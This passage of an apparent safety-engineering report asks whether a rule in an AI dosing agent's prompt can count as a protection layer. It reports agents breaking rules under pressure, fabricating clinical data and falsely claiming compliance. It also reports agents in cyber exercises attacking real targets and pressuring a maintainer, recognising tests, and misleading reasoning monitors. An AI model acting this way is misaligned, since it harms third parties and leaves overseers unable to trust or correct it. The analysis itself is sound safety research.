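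In other transcripts, the constraint failed without any error in perception or task reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol, given a list of the objects, refused in every text sample to stab the doll. Given the same list while controlling the simulated arm, it correctly identified the doll as the target and attempted the stab every time. Such failures make the constraint's PFD harder to predict. The study's evidence is limited because each task had one wording, each model had few trials per task, and a language model labelled the simulated runs. The study also tested trained caution, and a rule written in the prompt might have done better.

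### Failures that leave the rule intact

The obvious objection is that a failure in one part of the agent's work need not spread to the rest. Two examples are the slip that adds a zero to the dose and the change of flow unit, which leaves the limit of 100 usable. The objection is correct and shows that the rule has some value, but it doesn't yet give the works a number to use in the calculation.

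The difficulty is that situations which lead an agent to order an overdose also tend to be situations in which its rule works badly. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, describes this with a model that Eckhardt and Lee devised for redundant programs. Applied to the water works, let $b$ be the chance that the agent orders an overdose in a given situation, and $t$ the chance that the rule fails to stop it there. Averaged over all situations, the chance that an overdose gets through is

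$$P = E[b]\,E[t] + \text{Cov}(b,t)$$

The covariance is positive when $b$ and $t$ are high in the same situations. Suppose the agent has the wrong flow in one test situation out of 100. With the right flow, it orders an overdose once in 1,000 situations, and the rule misses 5% of overdoses. With the wrong flow, it orders an overdose half the time, and the rule misses 95% of them.

On average, the rule's miss rate is only 5.9%, and multiplying the averages gives 0.00035. The true figure is 0.0048, nearly 14 times higher, because the rule misses 80% of the overdoses the agent actually orders. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds as long as bad information makes both the dose and the check worse, even if some failures leave the rule working.

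### The comparison with human operators

Human operators also follow rules only through their own reading, reasoning and choice, yet engineers count an operator's response to an alarm as a safeguard. Denying an agent the same credit may look like prejudice.

The comparison is fair, but it does not support counting the agent's rule as a safeguard. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, explain that operators get no credit for correcting their own errors because the cause, such as fatigue, distraction, faulty instructions or lack of knowledge, may still be present when the correction is due. An agent with the wrong flow figure has the same problem, because the figure remains in its prompt and, if it has saved a note, in its memory on later turns.

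Even when something other than the operator caused the problem, a plant can count the operator's response as a safeguard only if it has a written troubleshooting guide and regular drills, as well as training and audits. Bridges and colleagues say some companies wrongly think a procedure and a training programme are enough to claim a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1. A rule in an AI system's prompt is at best equivalent to the procedure, which is not enough on its own.

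For plants without drill data, the paper's formula multiplies a base error rate of 0.0008 by factors for practice and working conditions. If an operator practises the response once a year, the factor is about 27 and the PFD is about 0.02. Written procedures of the quality the paper calls normal for the process industry add another factor of 20, which raises the PFD to 0.44. The response then gets no credit, because the method allows none above 0.1.

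The paper also reports drills at three companies. The drills in its table add up to 98, on 12 different alarms, and the operators passed every one. At 95% confidence, 98 drills without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. The paper recommends doubling the rate to account for the stress of a real event, which gives 6%. These figures pool all the alarms, and five drills without a failure on a single alarm are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Bridges and colleagues defend pooling by arguing that people process similar situations in similar ways.

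The same assumption would be hard to defend for current models. On the real arm, Sun and colleagues recorded 70 refusals in 118 trials with the doll and none in 120 trials with the task of putting a screwdriver into a toaster. A plant can drill an agent thousands of times overnight, which it can't do with an operator. But it would need to drill the agent on each hazard separately, and there is no agreed correction for the difference between a drill and real operation like the one engineers have for stress.

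Companies also disagree about how far to count people as a safeguard. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some give no credit for alarms, while others credit them with reducing risk by a factor of up to 100. For human errors with unacceptable consequences, Bridges and colleagues recommend engineered remedies that do not depend on the person who erred. One is a captive key that opens one valve but cannot be removed until the operator has put another valve in the right position.

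The objection does hold for a different arrangement, in which an agent has the operator's job of responding to an alarm about a failed pump and no part in running the pump. The agent's response could then be independent of the initiating event, but the agent would have to pass the same tests as an operator.

### Self-diagnosis and the external watchdog

Safety controllers check themselves, and engineers give them credit for it. A certified controller runs automatic tests many times a day. It writes patterns to its memory and reads them back, for instance, and it shuts the process down if a test fails. Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of dangerous failures that these tests detect. For a single controller that shuts down promptly when it finds a fault, the average PFD is roughly

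$$\text{PFD} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda\,(1 - \text{DC})\,T$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate of dangerous failures and $T$ the time between full tests by the staff. The factor of one half is there because an undetected failure lasts for half the interval on average. With two dangerous failures per million hours and a full test every year, the PFD is 0.0088 without self-tests and 0.00088 with a coverage of 90%. Checking oneself can therefore be worth a factor of ten.

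One reason not to credit an agent for checking its own doses is that it has no known correct answer to compare its judgement with. By contrast, the controller's tests look for faults from a known list, and each test has a known correct result, so the designers can work out which faults the tests detect and how common those faults are. According to ASD's ACSC and its partners, developers typically train language models to produce text that people rate highly, not to recognise when a question lies outside their knowledge.

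Self-tests also miss some faults. A frozen processor cannot report that it has frozen, so designers add a watchdog, an external timer with its own clock. The processor must signal the timer at regular intervals. If the signal stops, the watchdog cuts the outputs and the valve moves to its safe position. A watchdog could detect that the dosing agent had crashed, but it would not trip if the agent kept running on time and sent 150 grams every 15 minutes.

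Neither the self-tests nor the watchdog detects a wrong specification. If an engineer types a threshold of 90 instead of 9, the controller passes every test and never shuts the valve in time. The wrong flow in the agent's prompt is much more like that mistake than like a faulty memory chip.

A simpler answer is that self-diagnosis improves the PFD of the layer that contains the controller but never adds another layer. By the same logic, an agent's self-checks belong in the initiating frequency, as its rule does, and could not become a second protection against the agent.

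### Refusals inside the model

The agent may be less of a single unit than this argument suggests. Developers train a model's refusals partly separately from its skills, so a refusal might still hold when the model's reasoning about the task goes wrong.

Some evidence for this comes from a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, as described in *Minionese* (2026). They found that a single direction in a model's internal activity, meaning a particular pattern across its artificial neurons, controls refusal. Removing the pattern suppresses refusals of harmful requests, and adding it produces refusals of harmless ones. Later studies found several such directions.

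*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal states of three small open models at two points in the prompt. At the end of the user's request, the states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. After the formatting text that follows the request, they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

To test whether the harmfulness and refusal patterns were separate, the researchers asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness pattern changed their answer from no to yes, but adding the refusal pattern did not. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) adds that in models that reason at length before answering, researchers can largely predict refusal or compliance from the internal state at the start of the reasoning. A refusal settled that early would not be affected by a mistake the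 model makes later, while calculating a dose.

However, it could not respond to that mistake either. "Set the dose for the next 15 minutes" is a harmless request, and the danger appears only once the agent arrives at 150 grams. Sun and colleagues saw something similar on the real arm, where only 12 of 214 safety refusals came mid-task. In 11 of those 12, the warning sign was already legible in the model's first image.

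The separation that Zhao and colleagues found between recognising harm and refusing also doesn't provide a backup. A backup would work if either part worked, but a refusal requires the model to recognise the harm and then produce the refusal. If each step works 90% of the time and they fail independently, the refusal works only 81% of the time. Some of the attacks they studied suppressed the refusal while the model still internally represented the request as harmful. Both steps also depend on the same prompt, so if the wrong flow makes 150 grams look safe, the model has no reason to refuse.

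Two further papers count against treating refusal as an isolated component. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals on safety grounds with refusals because the model doesn't know the answer, and finds that they share a dominant internal direction. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) investigates whether the mechanism differs between conversation and tool calls, after earlier work found substantially weaker refusal in tool calls, which are how a dosing agent acts.

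None of this rules out a future model whose refusals can be shown to be separate from its task reasoning. The engineer would still have to consider what happens when the supplier replaces the model, because that would change both the refusals and the reasoning at once.

### Who checks the checker?

The outside protections aren't fully independent either. At the waterworks, the same engineer may have chosen both the limit of 10 and the SIS threshold of 9, and the same contractor may calibrate every sensor. A program that checks commands may read the same flow meter as the agent. The SIS would also fail a standard of strict independence, so excluding only the agent's rule may seem arbitrary.

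Ghanem accepts that independence is a matter of degree and proposes to measure it for each pair of system and checker. The measure is the checker's miss rate on the system's errors, divided by its miss rate on errors that testers planted independently. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means that the two tend to fail together. In the invented example with the wrong flow, the ratio is about 14.

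People trained alike also make similar mistakes. Knight and Leveson showed this with 27 independently written programs, which failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ghanem reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found substantial shared failure, mostly where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Diversity still helped, since a majority vote among three programs reduced the mean number of failures from about 387 to 131.

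Ghanem lists six things that two systems can share: training data, model ancestry, training procedure and supplier, surrounding software and prompts, method of checking, and the standard they check against. An agent and its own rule share all six. A second agent on the same model shares nearly as many with the first. A short program that divides the dose by the flow shares perhaps the flow meter and the figure of 10 with the agent, and the SIS shares only the figure. IEC 61511 requires sufficient rather than perfect separation, so a cut-off somewhere on this scale is not arbitrary, and the agent's rule is at the end with the least separation.

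The shared figure is still a problem. If a chemist misread a table and the safe limit is actually 6, then the prompt, the command checker and the SIS all enforce the wrong number, and adding a fourth checker would not help. Ghanem argues that automatic checks can test a system against a specification but cannot determine whether the specification is right. A person must decide that, answer for the result, and have the authority to stop the system from outside. An automatic watchdog may trigger the stop, but a person, who can also be wrong, has to be responsible for its thresholds.

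### Hazards on nobody's list

The strongest reply in favour of stated constraints is that interlocks protect only against hazards someone foresaw. Suppose a delivery note shows that the new drum contains a different chemical, one that the concentration sensors cannot detect. The SIS would do nothing, but an agent that had read the note and had a general instruction not to endanger anyone might refuse to start the pump.

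Engineered limits do have this gap. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a laboratory machine that an agent operates within limits set "by construction rather than by instruction". The control software applies the same interlocks to the agent as to human operators, and the agent has no safety logic of its own. But this safety layer has no model of the coating process, so it protects the machine but cannot check whether a recipe makes sense. Nobody has tested it against deliberate attempts to break it.

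The compressed-air can and a power bank that the robot was to put in water are good tests of how often agents would notice such hazards, because the agent has to infer the danger from what the object is. On the real arm, the models refused these two tasks in 8 of 254 trials. An agent that catches a few per cent of unforeseen hazards is still worth having if it requires few resources and does not refuse harmless work too often.

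An analyst cannot enter this benefit in a LOPA, though, because an unforeseen hazard has no named initiating event or consequence. Bridges and colleagues apply the same restriction to people. They do not count an operator's response as an IPL if it requires diagnosing a novel fault, although plant managers value operators who can do this.

### What would justify counting it

A stated constraint has some value because it can help with hazards nobody listed and with failures that leave the rule intact. However, the works cannot count it as a safeguard against the agent's own failures. The comparisons with operators and safety controllers don't change this conclusion, but they show what evidence is needed for a safeguard to receive credit.

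That evidence is easiest to obtain when the agent did not cause the problem. For example, an operator might enter 500 grams by mistake, and the protection would be the agent's refusal to pass the dose on. If the agent refuses in 29 realistic tests out of 29, the works can claim a PFD of 0.1 or better with 95% confidence. Doubling the failure rate to allow for real conditions, as Bridges and colleagues do for people, raises the number of tests needed to 59. The tests would have to run through the real dosing tool, because refusals in a chat window do not reliably predict refusals in control. The works would also have to lock the model version and the prompt, and repeat the tests after any change.

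For the agent's own failures, the 29 cases would have to be overdoses the agent itself was about to order. Their causes, such as wrong units, stuck sensors and misread notes, would have to occur in the same proportions as in the plant, and the agent would have to be unable to tell the test from real operation. Nobody knows those proportions for a new agent. Planted instructions have no fixed proportions, because an attacker who sees one note fail can write another.

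## How reliably AI agents keep the constraints they are given

The figure of 29 tests for a PFD of 0.1 comes from a short calculation. Suppose the agent's rule fails with probability $p$ each time the plant needs it, and that no trial affects another. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is

$$P(\text{no failures}) = (1-p)^n$$

A rule that fails one time in ten gets through 29 trials without a failure only 4.7% of the time. So if the works sees 29 successes, either the rule fails less often than that, or the works has had the kind of luck that comes up less than one time in 20. Statisticians call this 95% confidence. To show that the PFD is below some target $p_0$, the works needs enough trials to bring $(1-p_0)^n$ down to 0.05:

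$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)} \approx \frac{3}{p_0}$$

| PFD to show | Trials needed, all without a failure | Time, at one simulated trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 29 | Half an hour |
| Below 0.01 | 299 | 5 hours |
| Below 0.001 | 2,995 | 2 days |
| Below 0.0001 | 29,956 | 3 weeks |

The works can still claim a PFD below 0.1 if only one of 46 trials fails.

Testing is impractical for much stronger claims. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that may fail at most about once in a billion hours, as in aircraft controls. By the formula above, demonstrating that rate takes about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years on one machine. The paper also rejects combining several less reliable programs to reach that rate, because no experiment could confirm that the programs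 fail independently at such low rates.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for a year without failing, should give it only a 50% chance of running another year without failing. A higher estimate requires other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works, and such evidence is scarce for language models.

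### Where the formula stops applying

Nobody expects a constraint written in a prompt to hold for a billion hours, and half an hour of simulation is easy to run. But the formula's assumptions can easily fail for agents.

The 29-trial result is valid only if the trials are independent. If the supplier turns off the model's randomness and runs one prompt 29 times, it should get the same answer each time, so the 29 runs count as one trial. Selective reporting also makes the result invalid. Suppose the supplier tries 20 wordings of the rule, each of which fails one time in ten, and reports only a wording that passes all 29 trials. The chance that at least one wording passes them all is 62%.

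The trials also have to resemble real use. Suppose the rule fails in 2% of cases when the agent's notes are up to date and in 60% when they are stale. A test set in which one case in 100 involves a stale note would show a failure rate of 2.6%. If half of the dangerous cases in the plant involve a stale note, the rule would fail in 31% of those dangerous cases.

Even if a rule fails only once in 1,000 trials, the same formula gives someone who sends 2,995 different notes a 95% chance of finding one that works. That figure is for an attacker who guesses blindly and learns nothing from the notes that failed, but an attacker does not choose cases at random.

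When the supplier replaces the model, the count of trials goes back to zero. The trials also provide little evidence of how the agent will behave in operation if it behaves differently whenever it detects a test.

### Rules that stand in the way of the task

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, measured how often agents break a rule when they cannot finish a job otherwise. They wrote 97 office tasks set in seven simulated organisations with staff directories, documents and chat. In one task, the agent has to pay out a research grant, but the finance procedure requires two signatures and the payment has only one. The user has left, the approvers are away and the agent has no way to ask them. It can stop and report, or pay anyway through an exception meant for a different situation. Ordinary code then checks whether the agent changed what the rule protects, so the score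 doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the agent's motives.

The researchers put 12 open models (models whose weights anyone can download) through 13,968 runs. They varied where the rule appeared and how hard the surrounding software pushed the agent to finish. In the runs with pressure, the agent had instructions to see the task through, and it received up to six automatic reminders when it stopped early. The average rates of violation were:

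| Where the rule appeared | Without pressure to finish | With pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Under pressure, the model gpt-oss-120b broke the rule in 15.5% of tasks when the user stated it and in 89.7% when the same wording appeared in a document. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under pressure, the rule had appeared in the text given to the agent before it first used a work tool. In a sample that a language model examined, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning in 87 of 98 such cases. It usually gave the user's goal as its reason for overriding the rule.

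This is a reason for the water works to put the limit in the agent's instructions instead of leaving it in the operating manual. But a real plant has far more procedures than anyone would copy into a prompt, so many of them will stay in documents.

Individual models differed widely from the averages. Without pressure, six of the models broke document rules in 50 to 66% of tasks, and the other six in 0.5 to 6.2%. A model can also have a low rate because it fails to do the task. The small model gpt-oss-20b often used no work tool at all, which accounts for some of its apparent obedience.

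In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) put the constraints in the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions, and gave the agent a performance target it could not always reach honestly. In one of their 40 scenarios, an agent has a target of recruiting 50 patients for a clinical trial and may invite only those who meet the medical criteria, but only 30 qualify. The model Minimax-M2.7 declared without evidence that the laboratory values of the other 25 were data entry errors, and overwrote them with values that met the criteria.

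Twelve models attempted each scenario under two wordings, one that required them to meet the target and one that only mentioned it. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, while Grok 4.20 had violations in 62.8% of its runs. Nine of the 12 models had violations in at least 25% of their runs. Four language models graded the runs and mostly agreed with one another, but no person verified the grades.

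Trials can mislead when they differ even slightly from real use. In two of the scenarios, the work was nearly identical: the agent had to check whether experimental data met a statistical threshold and write up the result. The models committed violations in 66.7% of runs when the write-up was for a journal submission, and in 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. An engineer who had tested only the grant renewal would have greatly underestimated the violation rate for the journal submission.

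### What the prompts contained in the 2026 incidents

Benchmarks test rules that somebody remembered to write down. In the laboratory incidents of 2026, some important rules were missing.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

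AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It did not specifically instruct them to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that safety-trained models needed such instructions. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a company blog post, adds that the prompt named the networks inside and outside the exercise but did not cover use of the public internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the exercise look unsolvable by permitted means. AISI does not think the mistake fully explains what happened, since some agents misbehaved with correct instructions.

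The figure of 10 in 122 is some evidence about trained caution, not about how often agents break an explicit rule against deceiving strangers, because the prompt contained no such rule. Trained caution was the only constraint left on those actions, and in one model it failed often enough to matter. AISI now advises that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

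Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found four incidents of its own, again during cybersecurity exercises. All four prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but it did, because someone had misconfigured the test environment. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name closely resembled that of its fictional target, and deleted a user's account.

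"You have no internet access" is a statement about the environment, but Anthropic was relying on it as a constraint. No rule about outside systems would have been necessary if the statement had been true, but it was false and the prompt contained no such rule.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the transcripts with changes, which gives some idea of what an explicit constraint would have achieved. With Mythos 5, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came last in the prompt, 55% when one of the model's own turns followed it, and 40% when three did. The model was already in the middle of an attack in these replays, and Anthropic suspects that the model tends to continue whatever it has been doing.

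The dosing agent's prompt has the same layout, with the standing instructions first and everything else after them. The programmers could repeat "never exceed the limit" as the last line of every prompt. This would take almost no effort and may help, but the limit would still be a stated constraint.

The results for Opus 4.7 are more encouraging. In unmodified replays, it continued to act on the real company's system about 69% of the time. A notice on that system saying access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, most of it harmless reading, and a forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero. Evidence that the company was real made no difference, because the model was already treating the company as real and its own access as permitted.

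Only overwhelming evidence that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 did. When it was about to commit to the attack, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged this might be so from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in roughly 45% of replays either way. One unambiguous line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using that route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

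These incidents are part of a longer list. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes on its models, but its testing before release had not led it to expect anything this severe.

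A count of incidents does not give a failure rate. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious as its four, but only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to go on to the second stage of the search. A model without internet access has no chance to break a rule about outside systems, so dividing by all 481 million would make the failure rate look too low.

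### Agents that recognise a test

Training can greatly reduce violations. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models to reason, before acting, about a written set of principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions by one of the models, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

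After training, statements that the situation might be a test also appeared more often in the models' reasoning. The researchers found that covert actions were less common when the reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it did not, so they could not rule out that recognizing the test produced part of the improvement.

If the agent can recognise tests, the water works may underestimate how often it breaks the rule. Suppose the agent recognises seven tests in ten and always keeps the rule in those, but breaks it in 30% of the others. The measured failure rate is $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$, just under the 0.1 threshold. If real operation never looks like a test to the agent, the failure rate in the plant is 0.3.

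The error can also go the other way. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In every such case, the newer models had first stated, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They may behave better when the target is real, or they may wrongly call a real target simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

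AISI also cannot yet tell when the agents in its own incident understood that they were acting in the real world. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one agent concluded in its reasoning that the software platform was probably real but still treated the developers on it as part of the exercise.

Plant operators can remove some of the clues that an agent is being tested by feeding it recorded plant data, including the noise and gaps, so that the simulation does not look unrealistically clean. It is harder to confirm that no clues remain, because an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it.

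### Comparing the rates with 0.1

Based on the averages from Lee and colleagues, a rule in the user's instruction would meet the threshold of 0.1, but a rule in a document would not. This is at least the right kind of comparison, because each task, like a demand on a safety system, creates a situation where the rule is needed.

The benchmarks usually test whether an agent will break a rule when it sees that the rule forbids what it is about to do. The dosing agent with the wrong flow figure, however, sees no conflict between the overdose and its rule. None of the violation rates include this kind of failure, so the plant's rate could be worse than the benchmarks suggest.

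Agents could also keep their constraints more reliably in a control room than in these experiments. The researchers chose situations in which breaking the rule was advantageous, and Lee and colleagues made sure that nobody was available to give permission, whereas a control room has an operator on shift. Models might be more careful with a poisonous dose than with a missing signature, although the robot experiments by Sun and colleagues give little reason to expect this.

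Li and colleagues say that their benchmark does not support estimates of incident rates in deployment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is sceptical of such benchmarks in general and put little weight on them in its June 2026 progress report (METR, 2026). It relied on other evidence, including AI companies' own test results, and still concluded that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to do so. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

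Research on the alternatives to stated constraints is not much stronger. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. It gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty because each rested on only one or two studies in narrow domains.

No plant runs the average model, so the results for single models matter more, and some of them are good. GLM 5.3 broke document rules in only 1.0% of tasks under pressure. Claude Opus 4.7's 80 runs without a violation also look like enough to claim a PFD below 0.1. Li and colleagues are careful here. The 80 runs cover only 40 scenarios, and two wordings of one scenario are not independent trials, so they calculate from 40. They arrive at an upper limit of 8.8% for the failure rate, which is still under the threshold but does not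 leave much room. (The formula at the start of this section gives 7.2%, because it puts the whole 5% of doubt on one side.)

In these tests, therefore, the best current models can keep rules under pressure. But newer models are not always better at it. Li and colleagues ran predecessors from nine model families on the same scenarios. Between the older and newer models, the violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. Only two of the changes were clearly larger than chance, and both were increases. Grok went from 40.0% to 62.8% between versions 4.1 and 4.20, and GPT from 6.3% to 21.2% between versions 5.1 and 5.5. A plant that upgraded its agent from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 and kept the same rule in the prompt would have seen the estimated violation rate rise from below 0.1 to about 0.2.

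### The agent's account of its own conduct

All of these measurements rely on someone other than the agent to establish what it did. Lee and colleagues also examined the agents' final reports after they broke a rule. In 60 of 178 cases, the agent falsely claimed compliance. In another 49, it described the action without calling it a violation, and in two it left the action out. It disclosed the violation in only 67 cases, and in 43 of those it offered a justification. In one run, gpt-oss-120b published a status update without the required sign-off, and more than 6,000 email subscribers received it. The agent reported that the update was still a draft awaiting approval.

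The sample covers only tasks on which the agent kept the rule without pressure and broke it under pressure, and a language model sorted the reports. The results still suggest that the reports are least reliable where they matter most, because the six models with the highest violation rates disclosed their violations in fewer than half of cases, while each of the other six disclosed theirs in most cases.

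Questioning the agent helps somewhat, but its answers depend on how the question is put. When Anthropic's researchers paused the Opus 4.7 transcript and asked whether the model was authorised to access the company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company, it answered every time that its actions were not permitted. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary follow-up answers, and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that no operator would read.

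A fresh copy of the model can judge an agent's violations better than the agent itself. When Li and colleagues gave models the full record of their own violations to grade as outsiders, the models rated 247 of 298 as unethical. This could be a useful check, but it missed about one violation in six and relied on the complete record of actions, not the agent's summary.

The reasoning a model writes before it acts is also part of its account of itself. In July 2026, Anthropic said its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated, but Anthropic has since withdrawn the explanation. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model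 had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of the evidence. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact for signs of reckless behaviour. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring.

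In TechRadar, the executive from Mitiga advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim to be checked against the logs of the systems it acted on. At the water works, those logs are the PLC's record of set points and the archive of concentrations. If the agent reports a dose of 50 grams a minute but the PLC recorded 150, the operators should rely on the PLC's record.

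## AI agents on operational networks and human approval of their actions

Comparing an agent's report with the PLC's record reveals an overdose only after the pump has delivered it. An operator who has to approve each dose before it reaches the PLC could stop the overdose beforehand. Government agencies rely heavily on human approval in their advice about AI in control networks, and suppliers promise to keep it. Its value as a safeguard depends on whether the operator can check the dose against anything other than the agent's own account.

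### What is in use

Much of the AI in and around grid control rooms gives advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of the Texas grid, describes software that learns from data and gives operators recommendations during real-time operation. A wrong recommendation affects the grid only if an operator acts on it.

In a fictional maintenance example from CISA and its partners, a model predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It can read the plant's data but cannot write to the control network. The agencies name premature replacement of equipment as the risk, but a missed failure would matter more, especially if staff had stopped inspecting the generator.

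Other projects are still tests or promises. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are testing tools for storms, wildfires and cyberattacks in the laboratory's own operations centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. They hope to reduce invented answers by combining learned patterns with explicit knowledge of grid physics. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US energy department is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. GE Vernova's *AI Enters the Power Grid Control Room* calls AI "the way of the future for grids", but the company sells grid software, and the piece is marketing rather than a record of use. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), written at Idaho National Laboratory and a consultancy, is more sober,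 citing cross-industry data in which 95% of organisations report little or no measurable return on AI.

Language-model agents also act on physical equipment, but those at Argonne's X-ray source work on laboratory instruments rather than public infrastructure such as a water supply. Schneider Electric and its partners have announced agents that could initiate corrective actions in plants, but the announcement does not show that any are in use. ASD's ACSC and its partners write that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors", but do not name a plant. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* reports that attackers already use AI-generated scripts to gain read and write access to Siemens PLCs.

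A plant may also acquire AI without planning to. CISA and its partners note that suppliers increasingly build AI into control devices, and they expect devices whose AI helps to engineer and modify the control itself. They advise plants to require by contract that suppliers disclose such features and let operators switch them off. Without those terms, a plant that had decided against AI agents could receive one in a replacement controller.

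### What grid regulators have said

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. A commentator on the industry site Energy Central points out that NERC drafted almost all of its cybersecurity standards before generative AI became important, so they do not address it. The commentator also describes a discussion in which grid security specialists no longer debated whether to change the standards so that utilities can use AI with systems that monitor or control the grid, but how to do it.

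NERC reviewed these standards in 2025. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC vice president Soo Jin Kim said the operating environment is changing faster than the standards can, though she was speaking about control technology generally. Texas RE (2026), the regional reliability body for Texas, presented a ranking of industry concerns from the review. Attacks on AI tools came 18th, below drones and end-of-life equipment. That category covers attackers who target the tools, so it would not include an agent that misreads a maintenance note.

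Utilities have started to work on the gap themselves. The research institute EPRI has founded an initiative with more than 25 members, including NERC and the grid operators PJM and MISO. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, the members plan a risk framework that sorts uses of AI by autonomy level and sets guardrails for them, and templates for suppliers and utilities to document the risks. The templates could be more useful than the framework, because a utility that had to record how often an agent's rule fails, and under what conditions that was measured, would soon find that its supplier has little of this information.

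### The December 2025 guidance

CISA and its partners wrote the most detailed official advice on AI in operational technology. They warn against letting language models make safety decisions because the models are not reliable enough. A model can fabricate a plausible answer, and an operator who believes it may run the plant in an unsafe condition. The same concern applies to models that only give advice, since a model that recommends a dose can still lead an operator to make a bad safety decision.

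The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the control network. A computer inside the network sends readings to a buffer outside it, and the AI works on the copy. No outside system has a standing connection into the network. At the water works, a server on the office network would receive the flow and the concentration every minute, and the agent would calculate a dose there. An operator would read the recommended dose and type it into the control screen.

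This arrangement removes several of the dangers in the earlier examples. The agent cannot change the dosing tool, bypass it to reach the PLC, or reach the safety controller, whatever an attacker writes in the maintenance log. But the agent can still recommend a wrong dose, and the operator can enter it. The remaining protection against a bad recommendation is the operator and any equipment that can stop a wrong dose after the operator enters it.

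The agencies advise plants to "limit" AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop (a person who takes part before a decision takes effect), but they do not ask for a ban. They cite safety and delay, since an AI system may respond too slowly for the process it controls. They also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI rewrites control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person has to step in.

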